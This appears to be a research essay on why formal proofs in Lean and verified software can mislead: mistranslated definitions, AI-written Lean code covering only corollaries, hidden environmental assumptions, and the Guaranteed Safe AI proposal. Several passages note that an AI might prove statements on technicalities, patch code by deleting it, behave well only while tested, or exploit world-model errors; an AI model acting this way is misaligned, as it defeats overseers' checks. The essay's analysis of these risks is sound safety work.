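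Sampling is better for comparing libraries. If reliable readers check 300 random definitions and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. That wouldn't show that any particular theorem is free of faulty definitions, since a rate just under 1% could still mean several faults among 500 definitions. But the maintainers of a library like Tau Ceti could use sampling to learn whether a new model writes better definitions than the old one, or which subjects need more attention.

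For individual results, it makes more sense to decide what to read first. A definition that a thousand statements use deserves more readers than one that appears in a single paper. New results should also generally come before old ones. Avigad and colleagues point out that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem or the sphere-packing results before AI formalized them. The written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, by contrast, was mostly incomprehensible, and the Lean proof did much more to convince people. A misformalization there could have led mathematicians to believe something false.

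By this standard, reviewing the unread definitions in the classification can wait, because mathematicians already accepted the theorem based on the published proof. Review becomes more urgent when someone uses the same definitions to state a new result.

### All known mathematics

Formalization plans are now much larger than any of these projects. Hales reports that a group at Meta formalized a large part of 26 textbooks in May 2026. In September Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to translate "all known math into formal code", and asked people to imagine the next trillion lines. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, so a trillion would be 400,000 times as many.

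The amount of human review this would require depends mostly on how often the same concepts get defined again. In the code that the classification statement imports, about 2% of the lines are essential definitions. If reviewers had to read even 1% of a trillion lines, the cost model gives 400 million hours, which is 200,000 years of full-time work for one person or over 3,000 years for Mathlib's 60 reviewers.

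Suppose that everyone shares one set of definitions. If Commelin is right that Mathlib has about a tenth of what it needs, roughly 1.1 million definitions are missing. If each is ten lines long and two people read it, the reading would take about 450,000 hours in total, or 220 working years. Sixty people working full time could finish in under four years. This estimate is very rough, and Commelin's 10% is a guess from a forum post, but it suggests that human review of the basic definitions of mathematics is a large but feasible project. After that, people would need to read only the statement of each new result and perhaps a few new definitions, however long the proof.

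Under the error model with the earlier rates, about 11,000 definitions in a library of 1.1 million would start out faulty, and about 1,000 of those would still get past two independent readers. But most theorems would use only a small part of the library, and people could correct the remaining faults as they found them.

Sharing definitions also takes coordination, and rushing makes that harder. Rothgang notes that LeanPool, a collection of significant Lean projects outside Mathlib, allows duplicate or conflicting definitions. A reviewer who has vetted one project's definition of a concept must then vet the next project's version too, or find a proof that the two agree. Avigad and colleagues support formalizing nearly all of mathematics, but not as quickly as possible. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", and they fear that a failed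 attempt would waste millions of dollars and discourage better work.

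## Where review lapses in practice

The experiments on reading formulas show how people judge a formal statement when they read it. In practice, problems often start earlier, when people announce, quote or reuse a result before anyone has compared the Lean code with the claim.

### Announcing first and comparing later

The largest example is OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which contained 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Friedman objected that people considered the problems solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had a chance to check. In his view, the Lean files served as the justification, provided that each file states the same theorem as its paper.

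Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. On 12 November, Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that people still hadn't tested the release systematically. He saw no particular reason to expect failures, but in about 38 papers, roughly 13% of the results with Lean code, the code omits the main theorem.

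His example was the paper on Lech's conjecture, number 194 in the release. The multiplicity of a ring is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a geometric shape is at a point. The conjecture is that this number can't go down when one enlarges the ring in a certain controlled way. The paper has a proof with no restriction on dimension, residue field or characteristic. The Lean code proves only a corollary, which Buzzard thinks is already impressive. The full conjecture rests on the written argument alone.

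OpenAI never claimed to have formalized every proof. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it offers Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more as it obtains them. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI released the results while some of the Lean work was incomplete and published what it had. Other people overstate the coverage later, when they leave out details. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from the release, puts a "Lean" badge on each family of papers that has a formalization. A family can contain several papers, and the badge doesn't show which papers or theorems the code covers.

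The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean code protected the other papers, because all three withdrawals come from a single mistake. More than half of the papers had no code, so a mistake in a randomly chosen paper would probably have been in one of those anyway. Still, a complete formalization would have exposed a wrong sign that mattered.

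Similar gaps have turned up since. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a problem in topology, proves something other than the main result. In December OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the papers claim that there are infinitely many. One is enough to refute the conjecture, so only the stronger claim lacks a formal proof.

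Comparing each formal statement with the one in the paper before the announcement would have caught all 38 or so mismatches. The time needed varies. One theorem in the October release is that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own `riemannZeta`, so a number theorist who reads Lean could compare it with the paper in minutes. If all 290 statements had 20 unvetted lines each, two readers who each read every line at 50 lines an hour would need 232 hours in total. Noticing that a file is about a corollary takes much less time than such a full reading.

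Publishers can make it easier to compare a result with its Lean statement. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with a file that paired each main result with its Lean declaration. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that this left a reader with twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages. OpenAI gave the statements' review status as "agent-reviewed", so readers at least knew what kind of review had been done.

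### What the code establishes about the paper

Even if the paper and the Lean version state the same main theorem, the paper's argument may still be wrong. In September, OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a Lean version and a paper of more than 120 pages. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the Lean version the part that matters most, because it "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics". That is right about the theorem, whose formal statement other people had already published, but readers could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper too.

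Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called autoformalization. In one, the theorem is already stated in Lean, and the AI uses a written proof as a guide to finding a formal one. In the other, the AI translates a whole text, keeping every definition, lemma and argument intact. Success at the first task is easy to test because the AI can keep revising until Lean accepts a proof, but Lean doesn't check whether that proof still resembles the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

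This is how the chatbot turned a faulty proof about x³ − x² − x + 1 into a correct one. The wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², is not a harmless slip, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while the polynomial is 1, which contradicts the claim it was supposed to prove. Another example starts from a correct proof that the trace of A² is never negative for a symmetric matrix A. The written proof first changes to a more convenient basis, but the chatbot's Lean version skips that step and shows directly that the trace is a sum of squares. Both proofs are correct, but Lean has checked only the chatbot's version.

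The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work are of the same kind, and some matter more than others. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns the solution φ of Nφ = F, where N is a kind of derivative. It bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

The extra derivative comes from an infinite sum over the points k of a two-dimensional grid. Both proofs need this sum to converge. In the paper, the terms shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which takes four extra derivatives. In the Lean proof, they shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which takes five. Any power above 2 is enough for convergence, so the paper's argument seems to hold at this point, and the Lean proof uses a higher power than it needs.

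A second mismatch, which is harder to dismiss, concerns a bound on a term involving the pressure. The paper bounds this term by a measure of the size of the difference between two solutions within a certain region. The Lean bound also involves how quickly that difference varies from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. Anyone who cited the paper's pressure estimate as checked in Lean would be mistaken, even if the estimate is true.

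Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They also predict substantial mismatches in OpenAI's related result about the Euler equations, though only from a preliminary look. They worry that a famous theorem's verified formal proof could help a faulty written proof enter the literature. Mathematicians learn methods from written proofs, and future AI models would train on the faulty one.

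The easiest remedy is for the announcement to state which theorem Lean has checked and that the written proof still needs a referee, though this makes the announcement somewhat less impressive. Checking the paper itself takes far more work. Bastounis and colleagues describe comparing the written proof with the Lean proof by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

An AI model can do some of this work. GPT-6 Astra found each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in just over three minutes. At that rate, checking 200 lemmas and estimates would take about ten hours of machine time. But the researchers had told the model where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation. A person would also have to go through any false alarms it raised on lemmas that match, and it is unknown how many there would be.

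### A theorem about the difficulty of translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result, which they summarise by calling faithful autoformalization "harder than any computational problem". It starts from an imaginary textbook with a numbered list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, all with whole-number coefficients. For one entry, pₑ, the textbook defines nₑ as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

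pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

The remark is trivial if rₑ exists. But rₑ doesn't exist if the equation has a solution for every n, because then there is no smallest n without one. For example, x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A natural Lean translation still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0, another junk value, when the set is empty. So nₑ becomes 0, rₑ becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark.

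A faithful translator would therefore have to know whether nₑ exists. The theorem is that when there are nine or more unknowns, no program can decide this for every polynomial on the list. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed how to turn any computer program into a polynomial whose equation, for a given n, has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n.
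2. For such a polynomial, nₑ exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs forever.
3. Suppose a device could tell whether a program stops on any one input, which is already impossible. It could try the inputs one after another. If the program stops on all of them, this search never ends, and no cleverer method gets round the problem.

They also construct definitions that would be too hard for stronger and stronger imaginary devices, by adding more conditions of the form "for every" and "there is". No single device on this scale could handle all of these definitions, which is the meaning of "any computational problem" in the summary.

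The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text, always answers and never makes a mistake, but it doesn't exclude one that sometimes answers "unclear". A worst-case result also doesn't show that a particular short statement is hard to check. No program can decide for every other program whether it stops, but anyone can see that a program that prints one word and exits will stop. The example with two unknowns takes one line to settle. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis raises a similar question because the zeta function has no value at 1, and people resolved it by adding a condition.

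A human reader of the imaginary textbook can't always tell whether nₑ exists either. A translator can also leave the question open by adding "suppose that nₑ exists" as a hypothesis. The resulting theorem may be vacuous, but a reviewer can see the condition and question it.

A test lemma that the set isn't empty can catch the faulty translation. For most definitions, an AI prover can settle this quickly. Occasionally, proving the lemma will be a research problem, and then the right response is to keep the hypothesis and mention it in the announcement.

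### Definitions that change after approval

An approved statement can also change its meaning later, when somebody rewrites a definition beneath it.

One exercise in ProofNet is about closed sets in a separable metric space. The task is to prove that any such set consists of a perfect part together with a countable part. A perfect set is a closed set in which every point has other points of the set arbitrarily close to it. The interval from 0 to 1 is perfect, but a set with a single point isn't. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that Mathlib had no definition of perfect sets when ProofNet came out. ProofNet therefore used its own definition, a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. The later edition, ProofNet#, uses Mathlib's `Perfect`.

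According to the audit, the two versions are interchangeable on paper, but in Lean somebody has to prove them equivalent before swapping one for the other. Whether they are equivalent depends on the definition of a cluster point. In many textbooks, a cluster point of a set has other points of the set arbitrarily close to it, and the two versions agree under that definition. Mathlib's `ClusterPt` is broader because it includes every point of the set, even an isolated one.

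Under Mathlib's definition of a cluster point, every closed set equals its set of cluster points, so the older version would count a single point as a perfect set. The exercise would be trivial, since the whole closed set could serve as the perfect part and the empty set as the countable part. An attempt to prove the two definitions equivalent would fail on a set with one point. The later definition is an improvement, but a prover's success on the old version would be no evidence that it could prove the new one.

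The Riemann proof raises the same issue in a milder form. Its two releases have identical statement files but build on different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland compared the two and found that the top-level definitions were the same while some lower-level ones had changed. He added, "we have not checked formally that the two versions are equivalent."

Artificial Wasteland ran its own file of 32 theorems about the statements against both versions, and all 32 passed each time. They include the facts that the zeta function is zero at the negative even numbers and nonzero at 1. A careless change to the zeta function would probably have broken at least one of the theorems, but passing them doesn't prove that the versions are equivalent.

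The argument is stronger for the zeta function, because only one function can agree with the series and extend smoothly. If Mathlib proves both properties for both versions, the two functions can differ only at 1, which the statement excludes.

Comparator wouldn't ordinarily detect this sort of change. It compares the challenge file with the solution, and if both import the same new version of Mathlib, both pick up the new definition. Freezing the versions of Lean and Mathlib along with the challenge file does help. This takes little effort at first but becomes a burden as the library changes. A project on an old version can't easily use newer results, and according to the audit, a benchmark can stop compiling with current versions within months.

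When a project updates its library, someone can rerun the test lemmas, which takes only computing time if the lemmas already exist. Proving that the old and new definitions are equivalent takes more work, because they usually have the same name and somebody has to copy one of them under another name first. That is worth doing for a definition that has changed in substance, as "perfect" did, but the tests are probably enough for a routine update.

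### When an AI writes the statement as well as the proof

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians was about to publish the solutions to First Proof, a set of ten research problems they had posed as a challenge. The mathematician Terence Tao expected a flood of AI-generated proofs, some trustworthy and some dubious. He wrote on Mastodon that a Lean proof can give extremely high confidence in a result, but that one written by an AI without a Lean expert's supervision may be unsatisfactory or even worthless.

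Tao described two possible problems with an AI's Lean proof. The proof may rely on extra axioms or on malicious code that interferes with Lean, or the formal statement may have a subtle error that lets the AI prove it on a technicality. He thought the second was a particular risk when an AI also wrote the statement. Comparator now deals with the first problem, though it takes some setup and computing time. To avoid the second, someone still has to supply a trustworthy statement.

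Meta's translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, released a few months later, shows what can happen when review lapses. The company announced a library of 45,000 verified declarations in around 500,000 lines, and reported in its paper that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who opened the files. One of them, Jack McCarthy, could not find any statement from that book formalized without a fatal error, and put the true figure at 0%.

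Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book, where Meta's figure was about 60%, and found that the parts the AI had proved were the parts Mathlib already contained. His complaint differs from McCarthy's because a theorem copied from Mathlib is presumably correct, but it isn't evidence that the AI can translate a textbook.

Meta's system did check whether the translations were faithful, but other AI models did most of the checking. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean community swiftly refuted Meta's claims. That may go a little too far, since the comments they quote come from a forum discussion and cover particular books, and nobody seems to have audited the whole library. But if McCarthy is right about even one book, the AI checkers approved a great many bad statements.

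Bastounis and colleagues also warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. This is a serious concern for definitions, because later statements inherit their meaning. It's less serious for theorems, because a mistranslated theorem with a valid proof is still true, so nothing that follows from it can be false. The harm comes when someone reads only its name, or the textbook passage it is supposed to match, and cites it as the theorem they had in mind.

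Checking a small sample of statements would have been enough to expose a failure on the scale McCarthy describes, and would have stopped the announcement. Suppose that half the statements in a book are faulty and that a reader misses 30% of the faults. The reader then has a 35% chance of finding a fault in any given statement, and about a 1% chance of finding none in ten random statements. If reading ten statements takes an hour or two, sampling ten from each of the 26 books would take about a week. A sample this small would not reveal rare faults.

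For a single important theorem, an expert should write the formal statement, or at least approve it, before the AI starts on the proof, as in the Fermat project and on the Lean leaderboard. The main burden is the expert's time, which is small for Fermat's Last Theorem but large for a subject whose definitions Mathlib lacks, where the few qualified reviewers already have a backlog.

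## Assumptions about software and the physical world

In a proof about software or a machine, an assumption can be consistent, precise and faithful to what its author intended, but still false. Suppose a theorem about a medical pump assumes that the pump delivers 2 millilitres a minute. An AI prover can't derive a contradiction from that, and the Lean statement may match the pump's manual exactly. Somebody has to run the pump and measure its output to find out whether the assumption is true.

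### A pump with a proof

Here is a small program that works out how long the pump should run, with a theorem about it:

```
def minutes (volume rate : ℚ) : ℚ := volume / rate

theorem delivers (volume rate : ℚ) (h : rate > 0) :
    rate * minutes volume rate = volume
```

The symbol ℚ stands for the fractions. For 100 millilitres at 2 millilitres a minute, the program returns 50 minutes. The theorem is true and easy to prove, but it depends on three kinds of assumption that fail in different ways.

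The specification, here the last line, is the formal statement of what the program should achieve. It doesn't limit the dose, and a running time of −50 minutes satisfies it when the volume is −100. A reviewer can find gaps like these by reading the line and trying some values, as with any formal statement.

The theorem covers only inputs with `rate > 0`, but somebody can still type 0 into the running program. Lean's division would then return 0 minutes, so the patient would get no medicine. The programmer has to make the program reject rates that aren't positive, or prove that the rest of the software never supplies them.

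The model of the surroundings is harder to see because no line of the code mentions it. The equation ensures the right volume only if the pump keeps to its set rate. If a kinked tube cuts the flow to 1.5 millilitres a minute, the patient gets 75 millilitres instead of 100. The model also covers the hardware, the compiler (which turns source code into machine code) and the people who use the pump. If the pump's chip counts only whole minutes, a 100-millilitre dose at 3 millilitres a minute will run for 33 minutes and deliver 99 millilitres. If a nurse types 1,000 instead of 100, the program will correctly set the pump to deliver 1,000.

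A doctor could review the specification, and a programmer could enforce the input condition. Somebody has to measure the flow rate and repeat the measurement as the pump ages.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how well such assumptions held in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers hold copies of the same data and have to behave like one. All three prototypes came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, and found 16 bugs.

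| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | A server crashes if a request arrives in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A server that carries out the same request twice would still pass |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success although the prover has crashed |

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they looked specifically for them. Protocols are hard to get right. The same team found 12 protocol bugs in a sample of one year's bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the proofs seem to have worked on the parts they covered.

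The 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the environment it ran in. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose messages or deliver them twice. Suppose a user stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request", and a second user reads "Request" and posts a reply. If the network then delivers the "NA" update again, the server restores "NA". A third user sees a reply to a request that isn't there, which is the kind of result Chapar was meant to prevent. Reading the assumption wouldn't have revealed the problem, because "the network is reliable" is clear, consistent and true of some networks.

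To save disk space, Verdi periodically replaced its old data snapshot with a new one, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely stored. A crash between the two steps lost the data. In another case, code generated from a verified function crashed when a server tried to catch up after falling more than 500,000 requests behind. The function ran out of a type of memory that the proof didn't cover.

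One of the specification bugs also involved a disagreement about meaning. IronFleet's servers ignored duplicate requests, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to turn the feature off, and the altered server still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their understanding of the property didn't include ignoring duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

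A good way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose and check that the proof fails. One tool automates this by disabling pieces of code at random. For one IronFleet function, the tool took 18 attempts on average to find a change that should have made the proof fail but didn't. For another, it took about 8,000.

The faulty connecting code, specifications and tools typically came to only a few hundred lines. A test kit aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs, but the team built it after finding them, so it would probably detect a smaller share of new ones. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs of the network-and-disk kind.

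*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post on kirancodes.me, describes a more recent case that follows the same pattern. Testing a Lean-verified version of zlib, a widely used compression program, with many random inputs revealed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The mistake was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. A second bug was in the unverified code that reads archive files.

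### The assumptions seL4 publishes

One way to deal with assumptions about the surroundings is to publish them. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its developers proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that its C code meets its specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted:

- About 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor) are correct on ARM chips, with a similar amount on other chips.
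- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code correctly manages the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code have loaded the kernel properly and put it into a valid initial state.
- The developers have identified all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs.
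- No device writes directly to memory in a way that damages the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel.

The developers know that the last assumption is false. An attacker can sometimes learn a secret by timing an operation, and the model doesn't include timing. The confidentiality theorem still holds for the channels in the model, but someone who read only "proved not to leak secrets" would expect it to cover more.

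Because of the assumption about devices, anyone who builds a product on seL4 has to leave out devices that write straight to memory or verify their drivers. Many disk and network devices write this way, and a faulty driver for one of them could overwrite the kernel. Somebody who installs an unverified driver for such a device loses the guarantee, even though the kernel and its proof haven't changed.

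The page says of the memory assumption that "you have to trust us". The machine-checked proof doesn't guarantee that the list of conditions is complete, so a person could have forgotten one.

seL4 argues that a complete list is an advantage, because it replaces many thousands of lines of code with a few specific things to examine. The list can also get shorter. On some processors, automatic tools now verify the compiled program as well, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. But the page concedes that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate them by other means. It advises readers who are worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead.

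Newer projects have to trust additional components. For a proof about software that imitates a processor based on RISC-V, an openly published design, the Ethereum Foundation lists the official description of RISC-V and the programs that translate both that description and the software into Lean. If a translation program had a bug, the theorem would be about slightly different software from what people run.

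### Specifications for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied AI provers to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), while verifying seL4 had taken about 20 person-years.

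Nobody wrote specifications specially for it. Many open-source projects already have fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned them into theorems:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single RISC-V program.
2. Another program adds Theorem's formal models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a theorem that the harness never crashes.
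3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The theorem is then regenerated for the patched version, and Claude proves that.

The proofs are typically about 600,000 lines each, but people need to judge only the harness, the general form of the theorem, and the models of RISC-V and Linux. The models are the same for all 239 harnesses, so one careful review of them would serve every proof. However, the library developers wrote the harnesses as tests and did not claim that they captured everything the library should do.

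In step 4, an AI could cheat by removing whatever might crash from a library instead of fixing it. The project penalised patches, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged and audited every change. A proof for a patched library also doesn't cover copies installed before the patch.

Writing specifications from scratch has risks too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark in which an AI writes Lean programs and proves them correct. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's creators had accepted. A harness that has run for years at least describes something the library does.

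### What the no-crash theorems leave out

Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing could not cover nearly as many, since there are more than 10^1,000,000 possible one-megabyte inputs alone. But some bugs appear only with large inputs, and the project found some that need tens of megabytes. If a library counts the bytes of its input with a 32-bit number, the count returns to zero after about 4,300 megabytes, and the theorem would not cover any resulting crash. The limit can be changed, but Claude would then have to redo the proof.

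A theorem about a harness covers only the way that harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library they wrote, which lets a program open data, read it in pieces and close it. The read function is supposed to stop at the end of the data, but it compares the requested length with the total size instead of the amount left.

Suppose there are 64 bytes of data, and a program tries to read 40 bytes and then another 40. Only 24 are left after the first read, but the function compares the request with the total size, 64, so it copies 40 anyway. The last 16 come from memory past the end of the data, which might contain a password. The harness reads only once, from the beginning, where the total and remaining sizes are the same, so the theorem about the harness is true even though the function still has the bug.

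Their remedy is a harness that tries every permitted sequence of operations. This requires rules about what is permitted, because a program that reads from data it has already closed may crash through its own fault. AI agents extract the rules from the library's code and documentation, and write those about order in linear temporal logic, whose "always" and "until" students and researchers often misread. The team checked the harnesses by hand and published them for 29 libraries. The theorems now cover more, but they are harder to prove, and people have more rules to review.

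Some harnesses check for more than crashes, for instance by testing that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. This is still a loose specification, since a program that "compressed" files by copying them unchanged would pass. Copying would not satisfy the published standard for the zlib format. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, in a separate part of the project, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows this standard.

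The models of the surroundings are also limited to a program that has a fixed amount of memory, runs on a RISC-V processor, and has a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time. Most servers use x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code from the same library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what two security companies believe is the first published proof to cover a whole Linux program of this type on x86, which is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

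### Testing a model against the real thing

The same project includes a good example of how to test such a model. Claude wrote an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. Because that description could have been wrong, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases and that the differences were known edge cases. Somebody still had to explain the differences, which affected about 850 programs.

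*Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) argues that this sort of testing should become routine. It recommends writing specifications that a computer can run as a "test oracle", which takes a record of what a system did and checks whether the specification allows it. For the pump, the record would be the set rate, the running time and the volume in the jug. If the specification allows only 100 millilitres, give or take two, and the jug contains 75, either the pump or the model is wrong.

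They also point out that people often discover what they meant only when they write it down precisely. Two parts of GCC, a widely used compiler, rely on incompatible definitions of a pointer, a value that tells a program where in memory to find something. One part treats it as a plain number, and the other also takes into account where it came from. A proof about C code has to rely on some definition of a pointer, and neither of these would be right for the whole compiler.

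Testing can't establish that a model is always right, which is why people want proofs. But testing the model is a good use of a limited number of tests, because the proof covers every case in which the model holds and testers can concentrate on whether the model holds.

### Approving rules taken from a document

Amazon sells a service that asks ordinary businesses to review formal assumptions. Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025, test a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. The customer's part comes mostly at the beginning:

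1. The customer uploads a document, such as a policy on employee leave. Language models extract a list of variables, each with a description in English, and a set of logical rules.
2. The customer reads the variables and rules and corrects them.
3. The service generates scenarios that the rules allow, and the customer judges whether each one should be possible. The customer can also save test questions with expected results and rerun them after each change.
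4. The customer attaches the approved rules to a chatbot. Language models then translate each answer into logic, and a solver (a program that works out what follows from a set of rules) checks it.

Suppose a policy grants parental leave only to full-time employees with at least 12 months' service. The extracted rule might be:

```
full_time ∧ months ≥ 12 → eligible
```

The rule correctly identifies who qualifies, but it doesn't exclude anyone else. If the chatbot tells a part-time employee with three months' service that she qualifies, the solver finds no contradiction. It reports the answer as "satisfiable", meaning consistent with the rules but not implied by them, when it should report "invalid". Many people would not notice that half the rule is missing. They would be much more likely to object to a scenario in which such an employee gets leave, so step 3 seems the most valuable part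 of the review.

Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". A paper from the company, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless and colleagues, 2025), reports soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never certified an invalid statement as valid. A system can achieve this partly by declining to certify statements it finds unclear, so the figure doesn't measure how many correct answers the system confirms. Neither number measures how often customers approve a wrong rule. Measuring that would take an experiment like the one with the Python programmers, using real policies and the people who administer them.

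The solver also has to take the facts of each case as given. If the employee says she has worked there for 14 months but the payroll records show three, the chatbot's answer can follow from the rules and still be wrong.

### Proofs before an untrusted AI may act

A more ambitious proposal applies this approach to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. In one version, an untrusted AI proposes an action or a design along with a proof, and people use the proposal only if the proof passes.

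Supporters of this approach argue that testing is not enough, because an AI system may meet situations that nobody tested, and a capable one might behave well only while it is being tested. A proof covers all the situations in the model, whether or not the AI that wrote it can be trusted. As in mathematics, people would review only the assumptions, which here are the world model and the specification, and they could reuse both for many proposals. In 2024, the British research agency ARIA began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the idea for uses such as managing power grids.

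The pump can show how it would work. Let x be the concentration of a drug in a patient's blood, in milligrams per litre. The pump raises it by r each hour, and the body removes a fraction k of whatever is there, so

dx/dt = r − kx

The safety specification is that the concentration x never exceeds 10. In the world model, k is at least 0.1 for every patient. An AI proposes a pump rate of r = 1, starting from x = 0, and proves that this is safe. At a concentration of 10, the body removes at least 0.1 × 10 = 1 each hour, which is as much as the pump adds, so the concentration can't rise further.

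The proof is correct, but a patient with failing kidneys might have k = 0.05, and that patient's concentration would climb towards 1/0.05 = 20, twice the limit.

Critics think this problem is fatal for the cases that matter most. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are always about models, and that nobody has anything close to an adequate model of a human body, let alone of a society. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the present state of the world. If an AI writes the model because people can't, people still have to review something enormous, in a field where even the experts don't know all the right answers.

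Errors in the model are more dangerous when the AI is untrusted. Even if the model is right about 99.9% of possible actions, an AI that searches through millions of them for one that passes may well end up with one of the exceptions. Loeffler and Stoll had a similar worry about an AI prover and the zeta function's value at 1.

Supporters reply that a useful model doesn't have to be complete. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One option is to replace exact predictions with cautious ranges. If the world model allows k to be as low as 0.05, the AI can only prove that r = 0.5 is safe, which protects the patient with failing kidneys. But in a patient with k = 0.3, the concentration now levels off at about 1.7 instead of 3.3, which may be too low to work. With more uncertainty, the range can get so wide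 that the only provably safe action is to do nothing.

Another reply is to keep checking the model during use and fall back on something simple if the model fails. Under the original model, the concentration after six hours can't be above 4.5. In the patient with k = 0.05, it would be about 5.2. A blood test at six hours would show that the assumption was false, and a nurse could stop the pump almost eight hours before the concentration reached 10. This works well when harm builds up slowly and people can measure it, but it wouldn't help much with a released virus or a leaked password.

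The proposal looks reasonable for pumps, power grids and other engineered systems, where people already have good models and can measure the results. I don't think the replies answer Dickson's objection for an AI that acts freely in the world, because a cautious range has to include the true value, and nobody knows how to choose such a range for something like the effect of a persuasive message on millions of people.

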